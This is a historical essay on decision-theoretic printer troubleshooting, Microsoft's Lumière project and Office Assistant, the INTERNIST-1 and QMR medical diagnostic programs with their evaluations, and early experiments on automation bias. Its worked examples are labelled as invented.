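Doctors usually try to identify a disease before they treat it, because the wrong treatment can do harm. Replacing a printer cable, however, may cost less than finding out whether it is faulty. If the new cable doesn't fix the printer, the old one was probably not the problem, and if it does, the job is finished. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013; first presented in 1996), Breese and Heckerman therefore make a working device the goal, whether or not anyone learns exactly what was wrong. The best plan has the lowest expected cost of repair, which is the average total cost of all the steps taken until the device works.

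*Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (1994), by Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, gives the rule for ordering repairs. For each component, the program divides the probability that repairing it will fix the device by the cost of the repair, and it starts with the component that has the highest ratio.

To see why, suppose a technician is about to try components i and j, and the probability that the device is still broken at that point is q. Trying i first costs qCᵢ + (q − pᵢ)Cⱼ on average, because the technician pays for j only if i was not at fault. The opposite order costs qCⱼ + (q − pⱼ)Cᵢ. The first figure is lower when pᵢCⱼ is greater than pⱼCᵢ, or in other words when:

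pᵢ / Cᵢ > pⱼ / Cⱼ

Swapping two neighbours that break this rule always lowers the cost, so the cheapest sequence ranks every component by its ratio. Its expected cost of repair (ECR) is:

ECR = C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂)C₃ + …

In an invented example, component A is at fault with probability 0.6 and costs 60 to replace, while B is at fault with probability 0.4 and costs 20. The ratio of probability to cost is 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B. Replacing B first costs 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 56 on average, while replacing A first costs 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. A program that ranked faults only by probability, as the Leeds program ranked diseases, would put A first, even though starting with A costs more on average.

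The proof assumes that exactly one component is faulty, that the cost of a repair does not depend on which repairs came before it, and that the technician observes only whether the device works after each repair. Each assumption can fail in practice. For example, once a technician has opened a photocopier to replace one part, replacing the part next to it is cheaper.

### Inspections, questions and service calls

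Some components are easy to inspect. If the technician can check A for 5 and replace it only if it is faulty, starting with A costs 5 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 49, which is less than 56. Breese and Heckerman rank such components by the probability of a fault divided by the cost of inspection alone. The replacement cost doesn't affect the order because the technician pays it only if that component is faulty, which is equally likely in any order. The 1994 report instead divided by the inspection cost plus the expected replacement cost. In this example, that formula still puts B first, which is the more expensive plan.

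Other observations give indirect evidence about several components at once. A driver whose car won't start can try the headlights to learn something about the battery. The program works out the expected cost of repair after each possible answer, averages these costs by the probabilities of the answers, and adds the cost of asking:

Cost with observation = C(o) + Σ P(o = k) × ECR(given o = k)

The observation is worth making if this total is lower than the expected cost of repair without it. In the version of the invented example without the inspection, repair would cost an average of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 if the technician already knew the fault, so no question is worth more than 56 − 44 = 12.

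The user can also call for service, which guarantees a repair at a fixed price C. The program recommends the call when 1/C is higher than every component's ratio. If the call costs less than 50, the owner of the invented device should make it immediately. If it costs between 50 and 60, the owner should replace B first and call only if that fails. Above 60, the owner should try both components and never call.

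In general, finding the best plan means comparing every possible combination of questions, repairs and service calls. Heckerman and colleagues calculated that the decision tree for only five components and three observations has nearly 340,000 endpoints. They therefore looked only one question ahead, much as Gorry and Barnett had.

### Evidence that a repair makes out of date

A repair can make a technician's earlier observations out of date. Breese and Heckerman give the example of a printer icon that turns grey when the network connection fails. Once someone restores the connection, the earlier observation of a grey icon no longer describes the computer's current state. But it is still evidence, because the icon might have been grey for another reason.

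Their solution was a Bayesian network with two copies of each variable, one for before the repair and one for after. The two sets of copies share one variable, which describes how the icon responds to the computer network. The icon may work properly, be stuck on grey, be stuck on normal or work backwards, and repairing the computer network does not change which of these is true.

Suppose the network is down 20% of the time, and the icon has a 90% chance of working properly, a 5% chance of being stuck on grey, a 4% chance of being stuck on normal and a 1% chance of working backwards. If the icon is grey now, there is a 76% chance that it will look normal after the technician restores the connection. A program that ignored the earlier reading would calculate 94%, and would underestimate the chance of the icon staying grey.

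Expert troubleshooters also tend to change a setting just to see what happens, and the same method covers this. If a document will not print on a network printer, the user can try printing it on a local one and then change the setting back. Breese and Heckerman compare this to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches to change diet for a while.

### A test on simulated cars

Heckerman and colleagues applied their method to printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars that would not start and gas turbines. They write that the models were easy to build and the plans were reasonable, but they give cost figures only for the cars. A computer generated 1,000 breakdowns from a Bayesian network of a car, and three planners tried to fix each one.

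| Method | Average cost per breakdown |
|---|---|
| Repairs in random order | $457 |
| Fixed order, starting with the components that are cheapest to inspect | $298 |
| Decision-theoretic program | $154 |
| Knowing the fault from the start | $127 |

The program avoided 84% of the unnecessary cost of the fixed order, so its shortcuts did little harm. However, the researchers generated the breakdowns from the same network that the program used to diagnose them. They acknowledged that this gave the program the "correct" model, an advantage that no program has with real cars. The fixed order was also a weak basis for comparison because it ignored how common each fault was. The test did not include an ordinary mechanic, who would know this.

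### Printers and their owners

Microsoft built print troubleshooters for its customers on this work. The method suited printing problems because some faults are easier to repair than to diagnose. For example, a network that Breese and Heckerman published for these problems includes the driver file, the program a computer uses to control its printer. Checking directly whether that file is corrupt is extremely difficult, but reinstalling it from a disk is easy, so it makes sense to reinstall it without a diagnosis.

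Hewlett-Packard worked with Aalborg University in Denmark on the SACSO project (Systems for Automated Customer Support Operations). *Decision theoretic troubleshooting of coherent systems* (Langseth and Jensen, 2003) describes the resulting tool, BATS, which gave owners of Hewlett-Packard printers advice through a web page. BATS had a separate model for each of about 40 kinds of printing failure, such as pages that came out too light. Each model typically had about 30 possible repairs and 15 questions.

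The Aalborg team expected many users to be beginners. Someone who fits a new network card may not push it in properly, and may not notice. The probability that a step works is therefore the probability that the component is at fault multiplied by the probability that the user repairs it correctly. Suppose the owner of the invented device replaces B correctly three times in four. If the device still does not work afterwards, the probability that A is at fault is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, whereas it would be 100% if a skilled technician had replaced B.

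Langseth and Jensen assumed that a failed repair was bad luck and revealed nothing about the user's skill. They admitted that this works only if users are similar, and suggested separate versions for novices and experts. Pathfinder had a similar problem because pathologists differed in how well they read slides. Langseth and Jensen also assigned a higher cost to any step that might cause new damage, so that the program would suggest it later.

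By 2003 the tool was in use for printers, and the company Dezide offered it over the internet. Langseth and Jensen attribute the commercial interest to the millions of dollars the printer industry spent on customer support every year. But the account of its use comes from people involved in the project, and it is unclear how many printers owners fixed with it or how many support calls it prevented. The strongest figures for this family of programs still come from the simulated cars.

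### Lumière and the user's needs

A printer troubleshooter starts when someone reports a problem. In 1993, Horvitz, Heckerman and others at Microsoft began the Lumière project to find out whether a program could detect, without being told, that a user was stuck and with what. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes how the researchers began by having people play the part of the program.

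Experts in a soundproofed room followed the screens of volunteers who were working through tasks in Excel, and typed advice to them. The volunteers believed that an experimental help system was monitoring them. The experts did not know what the tasks were. They could often work out what a volunteer was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure.

Although the volunteers knew the system was experimental, they read its suggestions carefully and often took them seriously. When a suggestion was wrong, many started trying out the feature it mentioned. The expert saw this, concluded that the guess had been right, and sent more advice along the same lines. With practice, the experts gave advice less readily, broke it into small steps and began it with phrases such as "if you are trying to…". The published account gives no numbers, but any adviser that judges its advice by whether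 people follow it could make the same mistake.

The studies also showed which clues the experts relied on. Users who needed help searched through several menus, paused after a burst of activity, undid what they had just done or closed a dialog box soon after opening it. The researchers built these clues into a Bayesian network, in which a pause, for example, is more likely if the user wants help or if something unrelated has distracted them.

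Suppose, with invented figures, that a user wants help 10% of the time. A pause is three times as likely when the user wants help as when the user does not, and a recent search through the menus is five times as likely. A pause alone then raises the probability that the user wants help to 25%. A pause and a search together raise it to 63%, if the two are independent given whether the user wants help.

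Older clues are weaker evidence of what the user wants now, so the experts estimated how quickly to discount each one, sometimes as a half-life measured in user actions. The team also needed a special version of Excel that reported mouse and keyboard activity, and a small programming language to turn those reports into events such as "menu surfing".

The prototype covered about 40 problems with Excel and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions. The prototype opened a small window with suggestions when the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with a control like a volume knob. If the user ignored the window, it disappeared after a short apology and did not return until the most likely topics had changed.

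### What reached Office 97

The team showed the prototype to Microsoft's Office division in January 1994. Three years later, Office 97 included the Office Assistant, an animated character that was a paperclip by default. Horvitz and colleagues list the differences between the prototype and the Assistant.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
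| User's skill | Recorded over time | Not considered |
| User's actions | Patterns over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately from actions |
| Help based on the Bayesian model | Offered automatically above a threshold | Given only when the user asked |

The last row matters most for the Assistant's reputation, because people remember it for interrupting them. Steven Sinofsky, a manager in the Office group, explains how that happened in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. If a user started a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant offered to help write a letter, which Sinofsky calls "really the mistake". Anyone who accepted got a very complicated set of options, most of which people never used.

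The team also used the character to deliver ordinary messages, including the prompt to save a file. Sinofsky considered this the riskiest decision of all. As a result, even users who never needed help kept seeing the paperclip.

### When to act, ask or stay silent

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when a program should offer help that nobody has requested. It can be right or wrong to act, and right or wrong to stay silent, which gives four outcomes with a utility for each. Acting is better than silence when the probability that the user wants the service is above:

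p* = harm of unwanted help / (harm of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help)

This is the same calculation that gave the threshold for diagnosing Hodgkin's disease in the invented case at the start. If unwanted help wastes 20 seconds of the user's time and wanted help saves 30, the threshold is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%.

A program can also ask whether the user wants the service. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than immediate help to someone who wants the service. Adding this option creates two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the service. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. The figures in the table are invented.

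| | User not busy | User concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted help without a question | Saves 30 seconds | Saves 30 seconds |
| Wanted help after a question | Saves 24 seconds | Saves 24 seconds |
| Unwanted question | Costs 4 seconds | Costs 20 seconds |
| Unwanted help | Costs 20 seconds | Costs 60 seconds |
| Stay silent below | 14% | 45% |
| Act without asking above | 73% | 87% |

The Excel user who has only paused has a 25% probability of wanting help, so the program should ask when the user is not busy and stay silent when the user is concentrating. If the user has also searched the menus, the program should ask in both cases. Horvitz points out that other circumstances also change the thresholds. A large screen makes an unwanted window less of a nuisance, and a user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear.

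The offer to help with a letter looks poor by this standard. Someone who types "Dear" and a name is almost certainly writing a letter, so the program identified the user's goal correctly, but most people can write a letter without help. Suppose 5 in 100 letter-writers wanted help, and the offer took as much time as a question to someone who is not busy. It would save those five a total of 120 seconds and lose the other 95 a total of 380 seconds. The Lumière researchers had separated what users are trying to do from the help they need to do it, but the letter rule did not make that distinction. A user who had already refused the offer ten times was also much less likely to want it than a new user, and a record of the user's experience could have captured that difference.

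Horvitz tested his ideas in LookOut, a program that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If it could not identify the day, it opened the calendar at the right week rather than guess. Data from several users showed that people took longer to be ready for the calendar when messages were longer, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. Horvitz describes the design in detail but reports no trial of whether it saved users time.

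His formula treats each interruption separately, although their effects can add up. A person who has dismissed many useless offers may stop reading them, including the useful ones, or switch the feature off. Doctors react similarly to frequent alerts. The experiments with hidden experts also suggest that it is easy to underestimate how much time unwanted advice can waste, since a user can dismiss it in a few seconds but may lose several minutes by following it.

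*Jogger*, a later Microsoft Research prototype that reminded people about meetings, used three separate models to predict what a person would forget, how relevant it would be, and how disruptive the reminder would be. Vista had counted the time a controller needed to read extra data against showing it, but its users were already looking at the screen for that information.

### Why people disliked the paperclip

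Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor who studied how people respond to computers, recalls in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that Microsoft asked him in 1998 to show that the company could improve the Assistant. By then even mentioning the paperclip made users angry. Nass calls the Assistant one of the worst software designs in computer history.

Microsoft tested the character heavily in several countries before releasing it. Sinofsky says that testers praised it more often than most people would now believe, while many technically skilled users wanted to turn it off at once. Both reactions are plausible, since a volunteer who meets the character for an hour has little time to tire of it, and skilled users had the least need for help.

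For his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen characters. He found that people's reactions could depend on what they or the software called the helper, whether it looked like a character, and whether it behaved politely or told jokes. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes him calling the paperclip "almost a textbook case of what not to do". His findings make it hard to say how much of the dislike came from badly timed advice and how much from the character that gave it.

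Several popular explanations go further than the evidence, including one that blames the Bayesian model for the Assistant's interruptions. Horvitz and colleagues, writing a year after the release, state that Office 97 did not use the model for unprompted offers. Sinofsky writes that the artificial intelligence was not good enough to judge when the Assistant should step in, but the Horvitz account is more detailed and closer to the events, and Sinofsky's own example, the letter, sounds like a fixed rule.

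Nobody appears to have published a comparison with real users to support the opposite story, that the Assistant would have succeeded if Microsoft had kept the researchers' cautious method instead of a cruder one that made the character appear more often. Sinofsky recalls with some bitterness that a researcher told *The Economist* that the trouble came from using too little of the technology. Office 97 did leave the method out, but Sinofsky says the letter offer came about because Word already showed a similar tip in a yellow bar and the team thought the Assistant could deliver it. The method might have interrupted people less, but even human experts had struggled to guess what Excel users wanted.

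LUCDH's *Clip-who?* summarises another explanation, from the software designer Alan Cooper. He argued that Microsoft had misunderstood Stanford research showing that people treat computers socially, and had wrongly concluded that software needed a face. Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves, who did that research, also advised the Office team, according to Sinofsky, though Microsoft may still have drawn the wrong lesson from it.

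Sources differ even on when the Assistant ended. Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026) dates it to April 2001. That month, Microsoft (2001) announced only that the next version, Office XP, would turn the Assistant off by default, and explained that the software was now so easy to use that the paperclip was "no longer necessary, or useful". Users could turn it back on. Microsoft removed the Assistant completely in Office 2007 (Encyc, *Office Assistant*).

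## General diagnostic programs and the doctors who consulted them, 1982–2005

The printer troubleshooters dealt with one kind of failure at a time and chose among about 30 repairs. A doctor in general internal medicine may have to consider hundreds of diseases, and many patients have more than one. At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers, the computer scientist Harry Pople and Randolph Miller, who joined them as a medical student, built INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for the whole field. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)*, recalls that leading clinicians used to bring Myers their hardest cases. The group first tried to make the program reason from the mechanisms of disease, but abandoned that approach after a year because the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings.

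### Points for and against a disease

The program that followed relied on a profile of each disease, which listed the findings doctors had reported in patients with it. Writing a profile took two to four weeks and meant reading 50 to 250 articles. Myers listed a finding only if two separate groups had observed it. By 1982 the program covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and its successor covered more than 600 diseases and 4,000 findings.

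Each finding in a profile had an evoking strength, from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggested the disease, and a frequency, from 1 to 5, for how often the disease produced it. Every finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, for how important it was to explain that finding in any patient. Like MYCIN's certainty factors, these ratings stood in for probabilities that nobody had measured. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains how the program turned the ratings into points.

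| Rating | Evoking strength, if the disease explains a finding the patient has | Frequency, if the patient lacks a finding the disease produces | Import, if the disease does not explain a finding the patient has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The 1982 paper includes a profile of alcoholic hepatitis. Chronic alcoholism, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin and bilirubin in the urine each have an evoking strength of 2, and jaundice has a strength of 1. If a patient has all four, together these strengths are worth 34 points for the disease. The disease loses 15 points if the patient has no fever, because most people with alcoholic hepatitis have one. It loses another 10 for a finding of medium import that it cannot explain, leaving 9.

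INTERNIST-1 compared a disease's total only with those of its rivals. It treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise the patient might have both. It asked more questions until the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest rival, then accepted that disease. It set aside every finding the accepted disease could explain and started again on the rest, giving bonus points to diseases known to accompany the first. It could therefore diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it could not withdraw a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it.

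Miller compares evoking strength to a positive predictive value, the probability of a disease in someone with the finding. That probability depends partly on how common the disease is, so adding up several evoking strengths counts the disease's prevalence several times. An early version of Pathfinder had a similar fault. In INTERNIST-1, overlapping findings made the overcounting worse. For example, the program gave points for both raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine, although people with the first usually have the second. Miller and colleagues noticed that this favoured the most common explanation too heavily.

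### Nineteen published cases

For the 1982 evaluation, the Pittsburgh group used 19 cases, with 43 major diagnoses among them, that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969 from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. Hospitals choose such cases because they are difficult. The program received only the findings available to the discussant, the expert who reasons through the case in front of an audience before a pathologist reveals the answer.

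| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, given as the leading possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, close to the clinicians' 28 but well behind the discussants' 35. Of the 18 it missed, 11 were also missed by the clinicians, the discussants or both.

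The group had looked at 42 cases and kept only those in which the program's knowledge base contained every major diagnosis. This was a reasonable way to test the program's reasoning, but a doctor with a puzzling patient does not know whether the program covers the right diagnosis. The builders estimated that they had covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a difficult patient has three major diagnoses, the chance that the program covers all three is at best 0.75³, or 42%. At Leeds, de Dombal's team had counted a case as an error if the patient's disease was not on their program's list.

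INTERNIST-1's most frequent mistake, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case, it attributed a patient's low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder but does not result from it, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. In another case, it diagnosed a liver tumour instead of pancreatitis because it could not work out which organ was pressing on the stomach. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough to use on patients.

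Pople designed a successor, CADUCEUS, that could represent causes, timing and severity. This required far more detailed profiles. Myers said he had spent ten years on the existing ones and did not have another hundred years of work left in him. He and Miller kept the old knowledge base and moved it to personal computers as Quick Medical Reference, or QMR.

### QMR-DT and the noisy-OR

Several researchers from the Pathfinder group, including Heckerman and Horvitz, worked with others to rebuild this knowledge base as a Bayesian network called QMR-DT (for "decision theoretic"). *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) describes a network with 534 diseases in its upper layer, 4,040 findings in its lower layer, and 40,740 arrows from diseases to the findings they can cause. The team planned to add utilities later,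 so despite its name, this version calculated probabilities but did not recommend decisions.

Pathfinder could assume that a lymph node had only one disease, but a program for internal medicine cannot. The average finding in QMR-DT has about ten possible causes, so a complete table for it would need 1,024 probabilities. The team used the noisy-OR rule instead, which assumes that the diseases act independently and needs only one probability for each:

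P(finding | diseases present) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each disease present would cause the finding by itself. The remaining term, p₀, called the leak, covers false positives and causes outside the model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that disease A causes a fever in 80% of patients and disease B in 50%, and that the leak is 1%. A patient with both diseases has a fever with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. If 2% of patients have A and 5% have B, a fever raises the probability of A to 32% and of B to 51%, and there is a 19% chance that the patient has neither. If a laboratory test then proves that the patient has B, the probability of A drops to 3.5%, because B is enough to explain the fever. INTERNIST-1 approximated this effect by deleting the findings that an accepted disease could explain. QMR-DT instead lowers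 the probability of the other diseases by degrees, and a later result can raise it again.

The rule cannot represent a disease that suppresses a finding, because adding a disease can only make the finding more probable. Shwe and colleagues list other assumptions they knew to be false in places. The network treats diseases as unrelated, although a badly narrowed aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely. It treats muscle weakness and constipation as independent in a patient with an overactive parathyroid gland, although both come from the same excess of calcium. A disease is either present or absent, so the network does not distinguish mild from severe cirrhosis. The prior probabilities came from national statistics on patients leaving hospital, which probably makes them too high for serious diseases in a family doctor's practice.

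Exact calculation was also a problem, because 534 diseases can occur in 2⁵³⁴ combinations. The team estimated the probabilities by random sampling, concentrating on the diseases that a quicker, cruder method had picked out. Heckerman's *A Tractable Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (2016; first presented in 1989) gives an exact method. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many findings the patient has and roughly doubles with each additional one, so the method is practical for a patient with a dozen findings but not for one with fifty.

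In the second part of the 1991 paper, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared QMR-DT with QMR on teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, a continuing-education service for doctors. Of 62 cases, they dropped 21 because one of the knowledge bases lacked the diagnosis, dropped three that involved several diseases, and used 15 to develop the software, which left 23 for the test. They measured how high each program ranked the correct disease. To learn which parts of the model mattered, they also ran QMR-DT assuming that every disease was equally common, and assuming that each patient had only one disease.

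Because every case involved only one disease, the comparison could check that QMR-DT handled simple problems but could not test its main advantage over simple-Bayes, the ability to handle patients with several diseases. Neither QMR nor QMR-DT was tested under ideal conditions. QMR's designers meant doctors to explore a case with it step by step, but the researchers entered all the findings at once and used the first list it produced. QMR-DT used the older INTERNIST-1 vocabulary, in which reporting that a patient had no heart murmur meant ruling out more than 40 kinds of murmur, so the researchers ruled out one common kind instead. The commercial version of QMR still used the five-point ratings when researchers tested it with doctors later in the 1990s.

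### Four programs on 105 cases

By then, QMR had competitors. DXplain gave doctors access to its knowledge base over a national computer network. Homer Warner, who had led the 1961 study of congenital heart disease, helped develop Iliad at the University of Utah. Li, Haug and Warner wrote in *Automated Transformation of Probabilistic Knowledge for a Medical Diagnostic System* that it covered more than 2,000 diagnoses and 9,000 findings. Unlike QMR, Iliad gave each disease on its list a probability.

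Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, tested these three programs and a fourth, Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each. The researchers entered the findings using each program's vocabulary.

The programs listed the right diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions were relevant, and each program left out more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. No program was best on every measure. But each suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but judged relevant when they saw them.

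That last result is the best evidence in the study that such a program could help a good doctor. But if a list has 20 entries and a quarter are relevant, the doctor must pick out five diseases from 15 irrelevant ones with little help from the program. The researchers concluded that the programs suited physicians who could recognise the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. Jerome Kassirer, who helped develop the threshold approach to testing and treatment, gave computer diagnosis a grade of C in an editorial in the same issue of the journal, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994).

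### Doctors before and after a consultation

Friedman, Elstein and colleagues (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, measured whether people could use these lists. They recruited 216 participants at three university medical centres that had not helped develop the programs. A third were faculty physicians, a third senior residents and a third final-year medical students. After training, each participant worked through nine difficult cases, drawn from a set of 36 based on real patients. For each case, they listed their diagnoses, consulted either QMR or Iliad, and then listed their diagnoses again.

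The right diagnosis was on the participants' lists in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards, a net gain of 115 cases. After using the program, participants added the right diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117. Participants who started without the right diagnosis therefore gained it about 20% of the time, and those who started with it lost it about 15% of the time.

Students gained the most. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial with family doctors, gives the 1999 results without the students.

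| | Right diagnosis listed before | Right diagnosis listed after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty and residents | 46.4% | 50.8% | 4.4 points |
| Students (by subtraction) | About 25% | About 34% | About 9 points |

The students' larger improvement was only just significant (p = 0.048) on the researchers' score for the quality of a list. This improvement fits the abdominal-pain studies, where support helped junior doctors who were often wrong, while Sutton's more accurate clinicians had little to learn from the program. The students still did worse with a program than the doctors did without one.

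Nobody in the trial looked at a case a second time without a computer. Some participants might have thought of the right disease, or talked themselves out of it, because they had to answer twice. The limit of six diagnoses per list may also have caused some of the losses, because someone who added two of the program's suggestions to a full list had to drop two of their own. Dropping a diagnosis therefore did not always mean that the participant believed the program. As in the Pathfinder trial, one would need to know what the program displayed in each case to tell bad advice from good advice that the user rejected. Researchers later ran similar experiments on doctors using language models.

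QMR improved the quality scores more than Iliad did (effect sizes of 0.45 and 0.20, a significant difference), although Iliad used probabilities and QMR used five-point ratings. The two products also differed in their contents and screens, so the result does not show that five-point ratings are better. It does suggest that the method of calculation was not what limited the benefit to users.

### The "Greek Oracle"

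Two of QMR's developers, Miller and Masarie (1990), had already argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that the main problem was how doctors used such programs. They blamed the programs' slow acceptance partly on the ambitious model that early developers, including themselves, had adopted. In that model, the doctor gives the program the facts of the case and waits passively for its diagnosis. A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes, much of which the doctor spent translating the case into the program's vocabulary, typing it in and watching the program work.

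This design assumed that a doctor with a difficult case needed someone else to solve it. According to Miller, the team came to see that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, and that most are stuck on some part of it. The doctor also knows things about the patient that never reach the computer, and a design that leaves the doctor idle wastes that knowledge. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* reports that Miller and Masarie wanted to replace it with a much more interactive approach, with the user in control.

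QMR was their attempt to build it. A doctor could ask for the most common findings in a disease, or for diseases that resemble gout, and get an answer within seconds. The doctor could also enter a suspected diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings it explained, the expected findings the patient did not have, and the findings worth checking next. For a doctor with a firm opinion, this is more useful than a ranked list because it shows the evidence against that opinion.

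Users need to ask good questions to benefit from a tool that only responds to queries. When Miller's team demonstrated QMR at meetings of the American College of Physicians, doctors expected functions that it did not have and overlooked some that it had. Capable clinicians could not use it productively after an hour's lecture. They needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. QMR was no longer on sale by 2010. Miller suspects that its sales had faltered because buyers did not get enough of this training. He was a developer of QMR and had received royalties from it, so he may prefer this explanation to one that blames the program.

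The trial with QMR and Iliad did not properly test the argument, because it did not compare using a program as an oracle with using it as a toolkit. To make that comparison, researchers would have to give some doctors only QMR's ranked list and others all of its functions.

### Why doctors seldom used the programs

QMR cut the time for a simple query to seconds, but users still had to enter a full case by hand, using a vocabulary that grew to about 5,000 findings. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (2006), a study of a faster web-based aid, concludes from earlier research that diagnostic programs had not significantly improved decisions in real practice, mainly because consulting them took too long. The web-based aid accepted ordinary text instead of coded terms.

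The lists could also be very long. In Miller's example, a doctor entered four findings: fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count. QMR returned 135 ranked possibilities. The first, an infection of the heart valves, was sensible, but many doctors would have thought of it themselves. The unusual diagnoses for which a doctor might need a computer were further down, among many that did not apply.

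Much of the information these programs needed was already in the patient's notes or the laboratory's computer, but doctors had to enter it again. In 1993 and 1994, two groups described systems that linked QMR to a computerised patient record, but few hospitals had such records. Without a link, the program also could not start by itself when a patient's results looked suspicious.

Doctors had to decide to consult these programs, and those who most need help may not know they need it. The residents in the fracture study that Hasman cites, for example, were far more confident than accurate. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* adds that developers had concentrated on rare and puzzling cases, whereas doctors may miss more diagnoses in routine ones, because they do incomplete work on cases that don't seem difficult. The later trial with family doctors offered suggestions early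 in a simulated consultation, without waiting for the doctors to ask, and accuracy rose by about 6 points. That is slightly more than the faculty and residents had gained from QMR and Iliad, although the cases were too different for a close comparison.

Other kinds of medical software did not depend on a doctor asking for help. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials, 97 of which measured how well doctors and other staff performed.

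| Type of system | Trials | Trials in which performance improved |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic aids | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Reminders, such as for a vaccination or screening test | 21 | 16 (76%) |
| Management of a known disease | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 29 | 19 (66%) |

Ten trials are too few for a firm conclusion about diagnostic aids. If the aids were as effective as reminders, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Reminders are also easier to produce and check. A program can identify a due vaccination from a patient's age and records, and the doctor can see at once whether the advice is right, whereas a suggested diagnosis may take days of testing to confirm.

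The review also found that systems that prompted users automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for those that users had to start themselves. Most diagnostic aids were of the second kind, so their poor record may be due partly to this and not only to the difficulty of diagnosis. The gap was even larger between trials that had the system's developers among their authors, 74% of which found improved performance, and trials that did not, at 28%. Only 52 trials measured patient outcomes, and 7 of those found an improvement.

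## Experiments on following wrong advice, 1993–2026

When participants in the trial of QMR and Iliad dropped a correct diagnosis, nobody could tell whether the program's list was the reason. Researchers can measure the effect of advice more easily if they plant errors in it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began doing this with simulated flights in the 1990s. Later researchers did the same with electrocardiograms, mammograms and the answers of language models.

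Mosier and Skitka distinguished two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

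### Simulated flights

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

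| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid caused many new errors but still increased the total number of correct responses. It added about 11 correct responses where it was right and led to about 6 fewer where it was wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped helping if it had failed on more than about 20% of events, rather than the actual 12%. This estimate is rough because students might have relied less on an aid that failed more often.

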